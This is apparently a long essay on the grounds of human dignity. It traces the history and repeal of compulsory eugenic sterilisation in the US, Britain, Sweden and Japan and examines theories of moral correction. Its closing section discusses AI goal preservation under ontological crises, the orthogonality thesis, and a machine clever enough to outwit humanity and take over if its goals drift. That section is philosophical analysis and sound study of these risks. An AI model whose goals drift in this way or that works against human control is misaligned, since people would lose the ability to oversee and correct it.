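West Germany's Basic Law also put dignity first, and gave it much more force. Article 1 of the 1949 text makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. An early draft began with the statement that the state exists for the sake of human beings, not human beings for the sake of the state. Hoche had assumed the opposite when he calculated what asylum patients cost the nation.

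The drafters of West Germany's Basic Law also disagreed about the basis of dignity. Some wanted to describe basic rights as God-given. The preamble mentions responsibility before God, but Article 1 does not. Theodor Heuss, who became the country's first president, called dignity an "uninterpreted thesis" that different people could understand theologically, philosophically or ethically.

German judges still had to interpret dignity. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they were likely to die anyway. This is close to Kant's principle that we must never use a person merely as a means. Lawmakers could agree on dignity without agreeing on its philosophical basis, but the judges needed something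 very like one to decide a hard case.

### Four grounds that need no designer

Philosophers have since offered several arguments for equal human worth that do not assume anyone made us for a purpose. The hardest test of these arguments is whether they include people with severe cognitive disabilities, because these people rank lowest by most standards of worth and were the eugenicists' main target.

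Jeremy Waldron argued in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) that dignity is a high social and legal rank that once belonged to nobles and that modern societies have extended to everyone. An English countess, for example, could not be arrested for debt, and others had to treat her body and her word with respect. On Waldron's view, every human being should now have such a standing, including the right to a hearing before the state acts against them.

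A society can give this rank to someone who cannot speak or reason, just as a newborn baby could inherit an earldom. But the legal procedures that come with rank protect nobody if officials treat them as a formality. Carrie Buck had notice, a hearing, a lawyer and an appeal, but her lawyer appears to have been working for the other side. Calling dignity a rank also does not explain why everyone should have it. Waldron took up that question in *One Another's Equals* (2017), where he argued that profoundly disabled people share the same human nature as everyone else, though illness or injury has prevented its normal development. That is plausible for a child who suffered brain damage at birth, but for someone with a genetic condition, it depends on an idea of what humans are supposed to become, which is difficult to defend without some form of teleology.

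In *Human Dignity* (2011), George Kateb wrote that human dignity includes both the equal status of individuals and the stature of the human species. He wanted a wholly secular account, and argued that humans are the only species partly free of nature, citing their languages, sciences and arts as evidence. He thought this gave humans a duty to look after the rest of nature.

Kateb's account explains why the human species matters, but it less easily explains why each member does. A woman who will never speak has contributed nothing to science or art. If she shares in the stature of the species by belonging to it, so does everyone else, and achievement no longer explains individual worth. If she does not, Kateb's account begins to resemble that of Galton, who also admired the greatest human achievements and ranked people by their capacity for them. Kateb avoids this by treating each person's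 equal status as separate from the stature of the species, so his account protects disabled people mostly through equal status, and the argument from human achievement adds very little.

**A capacity above a threshold.** Rawls noticed that things can be equal in one respect while differing in degree. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre. He suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people are equal in the same way if they have a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a plan of life. If *c* is a person's capacity and *t* the threshold, the rule is:

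equal standing if *c* ≥ *t*, whatever the value of *c*.

Setting a threshold deals well with Galton's ranking, because being far above it brings no extra worth. But two people who hardly differ have unequal standing if the threshold, *t*, falls between them, even though the much larger difference between a genius and someone just above *t* doesn't count. Ian Carter proposed in 2011 that once we know people meet the minimum, we should respect them by declining to measure their abilities further. That explains why we should ignore differences above the threshold, but someone first has to check who is above it, which was the job Virginia gave its asylum boards.

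People with the most severe cognitive disabilities fall below any threshold of this kind. One response is to lower the threshold to the capacity to suffer or enjoy anything, which nearly all of them have, but so do many animals. Matthew Liao proposed in 2010 that what matters is having the genetic basis for moral agency, even if something has blocked that agency from developing. Most disabled people have that basis. But answering eugenics by locating human worth in the genes is uncomfortable, and the proposal would still exclude anyone whose genes did not provide the basis.

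The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability and needs constant care, rejects the search for a capacity that qualifies people for dignity. She argues that everyone is "some mother's child" and deserves treatment that honours the care someone gave them. This includes people who fall below every proposed threshold. The argument works less well for someone nobody ever cared for. We could say that such a person ought to have received care, but we would need another reason for saying so.

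The drafters' own solution was to rely on the agreement alone. Anne Phillips defended something similar in *Unconditional Equals* (2021), arguing that equality is a commitment people make and a claim they press on each other. She argued that looking for a property to justify equality makes it conditional on having that property. Paul Sagar reached a related conclusion in *Basic Equality* (2024), arguing that no property shared by all humans can justify equality and that equality is better explained by human psychology and the history of our practices.

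An agreement can cover everyone if its makers choose to, as they did with the words "All human beings". The most severely disabled people meet this standard more easily than they meet Rawls's. But they cannot help make the agreement or defend it later, so they stay included only as long as other people want them to be. The agreement also provides no argument against someone who never joined it, as Lapouge, who thought rights were a fiction, would have pointed out.

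### Moyn's objections

The historian Samuel Moyn questions how much the Declaration mattered. *The Last Utopia* (2010) argues that human rights attracted little attention in the 1940s, that anticolonial movements cared more about self-determination, and that a mass movement for human rights appeared only in the 1970s. If he is right, the Declaration cannot have ended eugenics by itself, and the long survival of sterilisation laws supports his view. Moyn also doubts that memory of the Holocaust was as influential as Morsink claims. *The Failure of the Universal Declaration*, by the legal scholar Dolinger (2016), likewise calls that memory the "supposedly basic inspiration". Cassin's speech shows that Nazi crimes influenced at least one important drafter, but not how far they influenced the rest.

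In *Christian Human Rights* (2015), Moyn traces the political use of "dignity" to conservative Christians. The preamble to Ireland's 1937 constitution invoked both the Holy Trinity and the dignity of the individual, and Pope Pius XII made dignity a theme of his Christmas broadcast in 1942. Spickard's *The Origins of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999) also finds Western origins for the core concepts of human rights. Roth answers that Chang, Malik and Mehta came from outside the West, though he acknowledges that other scholars stress Chang's and Malik's Western education.

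The Christian history of the word does not make dignity a Christian idea for everyone who uses it, any more than Malthus's politics made natural selection a conservative theory. But Moyn's evidence does affect what we can infer from the vote, because many of the delegates who agreed to leave God out still believed in him and supported human dignity for the same religious reason as earlier generations. When de Athayde withdrew the Brazilian amendment, he said that most people shared his belief. The Declaration therefore shows that believers and unbelievers could defend the same value together, whether they based it on the old ground, a new one or none that they could name, but not that people had found a new ground for human worth to replace design.

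### Is dignity without a ground empty?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept, because it means either respect for people's choices or nothing definite. A French case supports her. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf-throwing", a bar entertainment, ruling that the practice violated human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the man being thrown, complained to a UN committee that the ban violated his dignity by taking away his job, and lost. Both sides appealed to dignity, and Article 1 provides no basis for choosing between them.

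Many useful concepts, such as "cruelty" and "fair trial", are vague in this way but still have clear cases. Whatever else equal dignity means, a government that accepts it cannot treat some citizens, as Holmes did, as a drain on "the strength of the State" whose bodies it may alter for other people's benefit. Macklin's alternative, respect for people's choices, also does little for people who can hardly make any.

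A stronger version of the charge is that people who have no reason for holding a value will not know how to defend it, or whom it covers, when someone offers a reason to abandon it. The delegates had no shared account of dignity, and they wrote "everyone" and "all human beings" without saying whether this forbade sterilising people with mental disabilities. Agreeing on a basis for dignity might have forced them to face the question, but it might equally have excluded people with mental disabilities, as an explicit appeal to reason and conscience could have done.

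## The order of events: was the correction social or reflective?

Japan's parliament passed its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, the year the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *旧優生保護法に係るこれまでの経緯*, the vote was unanimous, and legislators worried about overpopulation and illegal abortions. Parliament kept the law until 1996 despite the Declaration and the discoveries about heredity.

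There are two explanations of why compulsory sterilisation ended. The reflective explanation is that people thought the matter through and saw that they had been wrong. The social explanation is that opponents, victims and outside events forced governments to stop, and that people changed their minds later or not at all.

### What each explanation predicts

If reflection caused the correction, the experts who knew the evidence best should have changed their minds first, and eugenic laws should have ended soon afterwards. Countries whose scientists read the same journals should also have changed at about the same time.

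If social pressure caused the correction, the first objectors should have been people with something at stake or an older commitment to defend. The timing should have varied from country to country with the strength of the opposition. Officials should have ignored good evidence for decades before giving way after a lawsuit or a scandal.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1912–13 | Josiah Wedgwood fights the British bill on mental deficiency | Pressure |
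| 1924–27 | Horace Mann Bond, Melville Herskovits and Franz Boas attack claims about race and test scores | Argument from outside |
| 1928 | Goddard retracts some of his views | Reflection |
| 1930 | Carl Brigham withdraws his claims about race | Reflection |
| 1930 | Pope Pius XI condemns eugenic sterilisation | Pressure |
| 1931 | The House of Commons rejects a sterilisation bill | Pressure |
| 1933 | Germany passes its sterilisation law | Setback |
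| 1936 | American neurologists report against compulsory sterilisation | Reflection |
| 1942 | *Skinner v. Oklahoma* | Pressure |
| 1945 | Germany's defeat ends its programme | Outside event |
| 1948 | Japan passes its eugenic law | Setback |
| 1974 | *Relf v. Weinberger* | Pressure |
| 1975 | Sweden repeals its law | Mostly reflection |
| 1996 | Japan repeals its law | Pressure |
| 1997–2000 | A newspaper scandal in Sweden leads to an inquiry and compensation | Pressure |
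| 2024 | Japan's Supreme Court rules for the victims | Pressure |

### Experts who changed their minds

In an early address, Goddard said that feeble-minded children were "trainable but not improvable". He and his colleagues counted an adult with a mental age below 13 as feeble-minded. About 47% of the white recruits the US Army tested during the First World War scored below that age. By this definition, nearly half the country was feeble-minded, but Goddard could see that most of these men managed their own lives, which suggested that the definition was wrong.

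In 1928 Henry Goddard told his colleagues that, with the right education, "morons" could look after themselves and did not generally need to live in institutions. He joked that he had gone over to the enemy. His retraction was only partial, since he still defended his Kallikak study in 1942.

In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham used the army tests to rank European immigrants. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) quotes his warning that America faced a "racial admixture" worse than anything in Europe, because America had a black population. Brigham had noticed that immigrants who had lived in America for twenty years scored higher than recent arrivals, and he inferred that the newer immigrants came from worse stock.

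In 1924 Horace Mann Bond, a young black educator, reviewed the book in *The Crisis*. Facing History and Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions* reprints his complaint that such tests had degenerated into propaganda. The following year the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, in *Brains and the immigrant*, explained the scores more simply by arguing that people do better on American tests the longer they live in America. His teacher Franz Boas, a Jewish immigrant from Germany, attacked the same inference in an article excerpted in JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. Another of Boas's students, Otto Klineberg, later tested black children who had moved from the South to New York and found that their scores rose the longer they had lived there.

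Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930 and called his study "without foundation". His main reason was technical. The parts of the army tests measured different abilities, so adding up their scores did not give a meaningful total. The retraction was honest and unusually complete, but it came six years after critics had correctly challenged the study, and Congress kept the national quotas until 1965.

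Institutions also changed their positions. A committee of the American Neurological Association concluded in 1936 that the evidence did not justify compulsory sterilisation. The Carnegie Institution, which funded the Eugenics Record Office, had outside scientists examine the office's files. They found the files nearly useless, and Carnegie closed the office at the end of 1939. Virginia continued to sterilise people for more than thirty years after the office closed.

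Expertise does not explain who changed their minds, since Fisher never recanted before his death in 1962. Goddard and Brigham each found a fault in his own measurements. Fisher's support for sterilisation depended less on any one measurement, so he could give up a figure and still support the policy.

### Britain and Josiah Wedgwood

The Liberal MP Josiah Wedgwood was descended from the potter who made the antislavery medallion, which made him a relative of Darwin. Darwin's son Leonard was then president of Britain's main eugenics society, so the family had leaders on both sides of the dispute over eugenics.

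In May 1912 the House of Commons debated a bill to let magistrates confine "feeble-minded" people, if necessary for life. Hansard (1912) records that Wedgwood wanted the state to provide homes for those who needed them but objected to keeping anyone there by force. The bill's supporters argued that it would save money and improve the race. Wedgwood answered that these were arguments from expediency, and that ideas about what is expedient change from one age to the next. He also complained that a bill affecting 150,000 people did not define "feeble-minded" and left the decision to doctors, whose theories changed every year. He thought the real causes were poverty and overcrowding, and said that the eugenics society wanted to breed the working classes "as though they were cattle".

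He was wrong to add that our ideas of justice, by contrast, never change, since many people once thought slavery just. But his argument does not depend on that claim. Anyone who expects expert opinion to change has a good reason not to lock people up for life based on it.

The government's own bill also covered defectives if preventing them from having children was desirable "in the interests of the community". The Spectator (1912) thought this clause showed courage. In July, according to Hansard, Wedgwood called it "about the most abominable thing ever suggested". The bill ran out of time that autumn, and Wedgwood credited a few Liberals who had fought it in committee.

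The government brought back a milder version of the bill in 1913, without the clause about having children. Hansard (1914) records Wedgwood's claim that objections had also removed a duty to list every defective in each area. Jarrett, in *The lone libertarian*, counts 120 amendments and 150 speeches by Wedgwood, but only three MPs voted against the bill at the end. The act remained in force until 1959 and allowed officials to detain, among others, women who had an illegitimate child while receiving poor relief.

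Wedgwood had allies outside Parliament. The writer G. K. Chesterton (1922) attacked eugenics in *Eugenics and Other Evils*, most of which he had sketched before the war. The doctor Halliday Sutherland argued in 1912 that tuberculosis was mainly an infection. In a 1917 speech quoted in *Eugenics in context*, he blamed eugenists for discouraging the prevention of tuberculosis because they thought disease usefully removed the weak.

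In 1931 the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the Commons to consider a bill for voluntary sterilisation, and lost by 167 votes to 89. A government committee recommended much the same in 1934, but ministers did nothing. Prospect's *Eugenics and liberty* points out that hardly any prominent British socialist had opposed eugenics in the previous thirty years. But the labour movement was wider than its intellectuals, and many Labour MPs suspected that any such law would be used on the poor. Catholics among them also had religious objections.

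The comparison with Sweden counts against the reflective explanation. Swedish legislators could read the same research as British ones, yet they passed a sterilisation law in 1934 and a wider one in 1941. The two countries differed more in their politics than in what their experts knew. But Britain did not simply reject eugenics. It already had a law for confining the people whom other countries sterilised, which may have made sterilisation seem less necessary.

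### The papal encyclical

In the encyclical *Casti Connubii*, issued on 31 December 1930, Pope Pius XI made two claims that do not depend on how heredity works. He wrote that the family is more sacred than the state, and that governments have no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime.

The encyclical gave Catholics a common position, but its effect depended on their political strength. In Louisiana, Catholic opposition helped defeat several sterilisation bills. The German government adopted its sterilisation law six days before signing a treaty with the Vatican, and delayed announcing the law until the treaty was signed. Catholic protest had more effect in August 1941. Bishop Clemens von Galen preached against the killing of asylum patients, and three weeks later Hitler stopped the gassings, though other considerations probably influenced him as well.

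*Casti Connubii* also condemned contraception and told wives to obey their husbands. Many later critics of eugenics would reject both teachings. They agree with the Pope's conclusion about eugenics but mostly do not share the premises he used to reach it.

### From Skinner to Relf

In 1935 Oklahoma passed a law to sterilise people convicted three times of certain felonies. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed two armed robberies. Fellow prisoners raised money for his legal fight, and in 1942 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him.

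Justice William Douglas based the decision on equal protection of the law. A man who stole chickens three times could be sterilised, but a clerk who embezzled the same amount three times could not, because the legislature had exempted embezzlers. Nobody had shown that a tendency to steal is inherited and a tendency to embezzle is not. Douglas also called having children a basic civil right, and warned that in "evil or reckless hands" the power to sterilise could make whole groups disappear. The United States had been at war with Germany for six months, and he may well have had Germany's laws in mind.

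The court did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. States stopped sterilising people as convicts but could still sterilise them as patients.

Sterilisations in the democracies did not fall sharply after 1945, as they should have if revulsion at Nazi crimes had ended eugenics. North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, most of them after the war. Sweden's yearly total peaked in the late 1940s, and the Canadian province of Alberta kept its law until 1972. West Germany refused for decades to treat the victims of the 1933 sterilisation law as victims of Nazi persecution. It began to offer them a single payment of 5,000 marks in 1980, and Germany annulled the sterilisation orders only in 1998. The war made the word "eugenics" embarrassing, but officials who thought of their work as medicine or welfare could easily believe that the German crimes had nothing to do with them.

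In June 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilised two black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a consent form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. The family sued with the help of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group. In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), Judge Gerhard Gesell found that federal programmes had been paying for 100,000 to 150,000 sterilisations of poor people a year. Most were probably voluntary, but officials had threatened an unknown number of patients with losing their welfare payments. He barred the use of federal money to sterilise minors or people unable to consent, and the government wrote stricter consent rules in 1978.

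Carrie Buck had no independent lawyer, but by 1973 the civil-rights movement had produced lawyers and reporters willing to take up a case like the Relfs'. No new fact about heredity distinguished the two cases, and Judge Gesell's ruling in the Relf case did not require one.

### Redress in Sweden and Japan

Swedish officials gradually stopped ordering operations on eugenic grounds, and in the later years most patients asked for sterilisation themselves. In 1975 parliament repealed the old law and left the decision to the individual. The change took forty years, but it happened without a great scandal, which makes it the best evidence from any country that officials corrected a sterilisation programme by reflection.

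The scandal came after the Swedish programme had ended, so publicity did not end it. Two historians published a book on the programme in 1991 that attracted little notice. In August 1997 the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about it in Sweden's largest morning newspaper, and the story spread worldwide. Reports such as topontiki.gr's *Υποβλήθηκε σε υποχρεωτική στείρωση λόγω νοητικής υστέρησης* (2018) still describe all of the roughly 60,000 operations as forced, well above the inquiry's finding. Victims had received nothing before the 1997 publicity. In 1999 parliament offered them 175,000 kronor each.

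In Japan, the disability movement had attacked the Eugenic Protection Law since the 1970s, and in 1994 the activist Yuho Asaka denounced it at a United Nations conference in Cairo. Parliament removed the eugenic clauses two years later but did not apologize. Many victims did not know they had been sterilized. The Diplomat (2023) describes an official report that found doctors often disguised the surgery as another operation. Some patients had "consented" because they could not otherwise leave their institution, the same choice that Virginia gave its inmates.

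In January 2018 a woman whom doctors had sterilised in 1972, when she was 15, became the first victim to sue. While her case was before the courts, Japan's parliament passed a law offering each survivor 3.2 million yen. DW's *Japan apologizes for forced sterilizations* (2019) reports that the government expressed "sincere remorse". A month later a court in Sendai held that the old sterilisation law had been unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *Japan court rules forced sterilization under Eugenics Protection Law was unconstitutional* (2019). It awarded her nothing because a rule ends claims for damages after 20 years.

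The Supreme Court removed this obstacle on 3 July 2024, when it held that the state would be abusing its rights if it used the time limit against victims of forced sterilisation. It also found that the sterilisation law went "significantly against the idea of respect for individual dignity and personality", as quoted in JURIST's *Japan top court finds forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* (2024). The first plaintiff then settled for 15 million yen, over six years after she filed her suit, according to Japan Today's *Japan's 1st forced sterilization plaintiff gets ¥15 mil settlement*.

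A new act followed in October 2024. It pays 15 million yen to each person sterilised, 5 million to spouses and 2 million to people who had abortions under the former Eugenic Protection Law. The Children and Families Agency's *「旧優生保護法に基づく優生手術等を受けた者等に対する補償金等の支給等に関する法律」等の施行について* (2025) reproduces the act's preamble, which calls the prevention of "inferior" births a mistaken aim and so rejects the goal of eugenics as well as its methods.

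Few victims have come forward. The Japan Times (2024) reported that only 1,129 people had applied under the 2019 law by August 2024, partly because the government did not notify individuals for fear of invading their privacy. By the end of September 2026, officials had received 2,847 claims under the new act and approved 2,061, according to government figures in 春夏冬 (2026), *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定 本人の補償金は8件 9月末の累計認定は2061件*. Only 933 of the approvals were for the 15 million yen due to sterilised people themselves, equal to under 4% of the 24,993 operations listed in Hiroshima Prefecture's *旧優生保護法補償金等支給法への対応状況について*. Many of the other sterilised people have died. Koji Niisato, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, suggested in *Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims* that some survivors have never heard of the act, and that others stay silent because eugenic attitudes persist.

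### Theories of moral correction

Philosophers disagree about how people come to correct a moral mistake, and the history of eugenics is a useful test of their theories.

Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which we compare our general principles with our firm judgments about particular cases, and revise whichever we trust less until they agree. Goddard did something similar when his definition implied that half of all recruits were feeble-minded. But the method starts from whatever judgments a person already has, so it can help people who are already troubled improve their opinions without explaining how they became troubled. Someone who feels no discomfort about sterilising Carrie Buck will find nothing to revise, and Fisher's views seem to have been about as coherent as anyone's.

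In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argued that people invented ethics as a kind of social technology. Early humans lived in small groups and often failed to respond to each other's needs, so they agreed on rules to make up for these failures of altruism. Ethics progresses when it remedies such failures better. On this view compulsory sterilisation was a step backwards, because it made officials less responsive to the people in their care. A eugenicist could answer that he was responding to the needs of future generations. Kitcher replies that a rule should be acceptable in a discussion that includes everyone it affects, each of them concerned for the others. The Virginia board failed this test because it gave Buck one chance to speak and ignored her answer. But the requirement to include everyone is itself a moral commitment, and this argument against sterilisation depends mostly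 on it.

Elizabeth Anderson argued in a 2014 lecture on the abolition of slavery that power distorts moral thinking. People who benefit from an arrangement are good at finding reasons for it, and argument alone seldom changes their minds. They start to think better when the people below them petition, sue, protest or disobey, which forces them to recognize that those people have claims. The order of events fits this theory well. George Mallory told Priddy that he was as much a human being as Priddy was, long before any court agreed. Bond and Boas belonged to groups that the tests ranked low, and they saw the fault in Brigham's reasoning before he did.

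Anderson's theory fits less well where the victims could not organise. Patients in locked institutions depended on outsiders such as Wedgwood, who, as Jarrett notes, had no particular interest in disability. Eugenics was also a social movement, with campaigners and petitions, so a movement's success does not show that it is right. Anderson can answer that eugenicists were mostly speaking about people with less power than themselves, which is where she expects bias.

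In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argued that humans evolved to adjust their moral concern to their surroundings. They tend to exclude outsiders when disease, scarcity or conflict seems to threaten the group, and can include them when life is safe. This agrees with the rise in sterilisations during the depression of the 1930s, and with Japan's sterilisation law, which TRT World's *Japan passes a law to compensate victims of forced sterilisations* connects with postwar food shortages. It agrees less well with Sweden, which was peaceful and increasingly rich when its programme peaked. Buchanan and Powell could reply that a perceived threat is enough to make people exclude others, and eugenicists worked hard to make people feel threatened.

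Buchanan argued in 2007 that many supporters of eugenics went wrong by trusting experts too much, and that societies need institutions that make it easier to withdraw such trust. Wedgwood had said much the same in 1912, when he told the Commons that nobody could argue with a specialist.

Anderson's theory best explains the end of the laws, and reflective equilibrium explains Goddard's change of mind. Social pressure and reflection also worked together in Japan. The judges would not have considered whether a 20-year limit could excuse the state if the plaintiffs had not sued. But they still had to decide the question, and the reasons they gave persuade people who were never under any pressure.

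### How much depended on luck

Germany's programme ended because Germany lost the war. Its government had silenced the critics who might have ended it from within, and even Galen's protest only changed the methods of killing. If Germany had won, sterilisation would probably have continued there and spread to the countries it occupied.

Elsewhere the war did less to end eugenics. Britain had rejected a sterilisation bill before the war, and the United States, though on the winning side, continued sterilising people for three decades afterwards. Victory mainly protected the conditions that allowed critics to keep working.

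The correction also depended on people who had kept older values while educated opinion moved away from them. Wedgwood relied on the liberty of the subject and Pius XI on the sanctity of the family. Bond and Boas held that people deserve to be judged as individuals. None of them got these values by refuting eugenics. If every liberal and every Catholic in 1912 had accepted that worth depends on heredity, later geneticists could still have corrected the predictions, but fewer people would have argued that the predictions were irrelevant.

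It was partly luck that such people existed, and that some of them were members of parliaments or had churches behind them, but they could speak because institutions allowed it. Wedgwood could delay a popular bill because the Commons let a small minority propose amendments, and the Relfs could challenge a federal programme because the courts were independent of it. On the day it adopted the sterilisation law, the German government also banned every political party but its own, so nobody in the Reichstag could delay a bill as Wedgwood had.

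## What the case shows about goals in artificial agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worry that designers will state a machine's goal in terms of one picture of the world, and that the machine will then learn a better picture in which those terms have no clear meaning. The machine would have to restate the goal itself, with nobody like Wedgwood to object.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can define its goal by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not include the atoms its goal refers to. De Blanc noted that people face such crises too, and suggested that anyone who wants machines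 to promote human values should find out how people reinterpret those values. The reception of Darwin is a well-documented case of such reinterpretation.

In episode *18* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong treated this problem as central to the field. A system that has learned what cars are can easily recognise one in a slightly different colour, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear what the concept should cover. Armstrong worried that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations more easily than its values do.

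### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The usual illustration is a machine with superhuman intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human morality perfectly and still not care about it.

This is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people confuse this claim with the much stronger one that we should expect almost no relation between intelligence and motives, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. That criticism seems fair, since a mind can be possible but unlikely.

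A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks that even the modest thesis fails, because some goals cannot be represented in a simple model of the world. For example, a thermostat cannot aim to protect democracy because it cannot represent democracy. But Bostrom said "almost", which allows for exceptions, and the objection does not rule out the clever paperclip maker, because its goal is simple.

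Fisher and Penrose are a mild human example of Bostrom's thesis, since both knew a great deal about heredity and disagreed about eugenics. But any two people are probably very alike compared with the range of minds he considered, so the example is weak evidence about machines.

### Gillis's objection

The anarchist writer William Gillis made a more interesting objection in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016). His argument runs roughly as follows.

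1. A machine that could outwit humanity would have to do original science, including working out how human minds behave.
2. Original science sometimes replaces the picture of the world in which the machine's goal made sense.
3. Humans get through such changes because they have no single fixed goal. A person thinks differently in the morning and the evening, imagines other people's points of view, and gradually merges the results.
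4. If this is the only way to get through them, any mind that can do science must be open to changes in its values.
5. So a machine that could never stop wanting paperclips would not become clever enough to take over the world.

Gillis thought a clever machine could still do great harm if its goal drifted from making paperclips to something stranger.

The weak point is the "if" in the fourth step, because people often learn science without changing their values. The computer engineer Wei Dai has observed that we still think in terms of ourselves, other people and ordinary objects, and use physical formulas when we need them. A machine might do the same. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) treats it as an open question whether engineers could keep an agent's ontology fixed without seriously limiting what it can learn.

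Darwin fits only part of Gillis's argument. He did revolutionary science and stopped explaining species by design, but he kept his view that the weak have a claim to help. He may have been open to changing that view, as Gillis would expect, but his science did not require the change.

### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc looked for a way to preserve an agent's goal when its model changes. Let *O*₀ be the old model and *O*₁ the new one, each with its own list of possible states. The agent's goal is a utility function *U*, which assigns each state in *O*₀ a number measuring how good it is. The agent now believes *O*₁, but *U* assigns no numbers to its states.

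His solution is a map φ from new states to old ones. To value a new state, the agent finds the old state that corresponds to it and uses that state's number. The new goal is *U*∘φ, which means "apply φ, then *U*". If a new state *s* partly resembles several old states, φ gives each old state *o* a probability, and the agent takes the average:

(*U*∘φ)(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*).

In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

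De Blanc chose φ by how well each model could stand in for the other. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the tables that predict, in the old and new models, where a step will take the agent. He also used a map from old states to new ones, which he wrote φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ. A good pair of maps makes

φ⁻¹ *T*₀ φ ≈ *T*₁.

Reading from right to left, the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the step there and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc required the same in the other direction, and a similar match for what the agent sees. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave this result:

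| New cell | Matching old cell | Value under *U*∘φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

Translating between the old and new models loses some information. If we translate the new middle cell into the old model and back, we return to the middle cell only 28% of the time. This does no harm when the goal is to reach the right-hand end. But if the goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the same map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5. The agent would then value standing in the middle cell about half as much as reaching its goal, though its designers had never considered that cell.

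De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large models. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) reads his paper as saying that small changes of ontology should leave the goal nearly the same, and adds that much work remains to determine which changes are harmless.

### No cell for a purpose

De Blanc expected an old and a new model to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. This was true for much of what people cared about in 1859, but not for the purpose of a species, which appears only in the old model, where species were designed. A sick child's pain appears in both that model and the evolutionary one, so anyone who shared Bentham's concern for suffering could carry it over unchanged.

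A small example, built on de Blanc's method, shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the old model has two kinds of human life, those that serve their purpose (value 1) and those that do not (value 0). They look the same to an observer, and neither ever turns into the other. The new model has only one kind of life. Let *t* be the probability with which φ matches it to a life that serves its purpose. The new goal then gives every life the value

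*t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × 0 = *t*.

De Blanc's measure of mismatch contains the term −log *t* − log(1 − *t*), which is smallest when *t* = ½. Every life therefore gets a value of one half, and the agent can no longer act on the difference its original goal depended on. The value is also arbitrary, because it would have been one third if the old model had contained two ways of failing to serve a purpose.

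Suppose that, in the old model, lives that serve their purpose visibly prosper and the others visibly fail. The new model also contains prosperous and failing lives, so φ can match them perfectly, and the new goal gives prosperous lives a value of 1 and failing lives 0. Spencer held something like this old model in 1851, when he took hardship to be part of a benevolent plan. De Blanc's method would turn that belief into a preference for successful people, and the translation would count as flawless. The method can preserve a goal but cannot detect that the goal rested on a mistake.

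### Was losing faith a crisis?

LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example of an ontological crisis, but Dai doubts that it is a severe one. The believer's world contains gods, the self, other people and lifeless matter, and only the gods disappear. Dai contrasts this with a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to objects that the new model does not contain.

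Dai is right that most of the believer's world survives, but his list leaves out how its parts were connected. Someone who thought that people matter because God made them for a purpose no longer has that reason to think they matter. One of Dai's readers added that it is harder to deal with learning that something is unreal than with learning that it is not fundamental. A coin is a real arrangement of particles, so the robot could in principle learn to find coins again. But if there is no creator, there is no purpose of his to find in any arrangement of particles.

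The evidence from Darwin's readers mostly supports Dai's view. Those who wrote about politics usually kept the goals they already had, so the loss of design cannot have disturbed those goals much. Even Galton, who spoke of a crisis, remembered it as a relief. But Dai thought that some changes of ontology might not end well. He suggested that there may be no principled way to translate human values into the language of physics, and that nihilism might then be a legitimate response.

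### Do real values survive by definition?

In a 2022 online post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that people may abandon many of their values if they come to understand the world much better. For instance, people who disapprove of betting may find it hard to keep disapproving once they see every decision under uncertainty as a kind of bet.

A reader, Thane Ruthenis, replied that real values always survive. On this view, a believer who loses faith may have valued something that came with the faith, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, and can now pursue that directly. Ruthenis compared the believer to a child who still likes cake after coming home to find that his mother was too busy to bake the one he expected.

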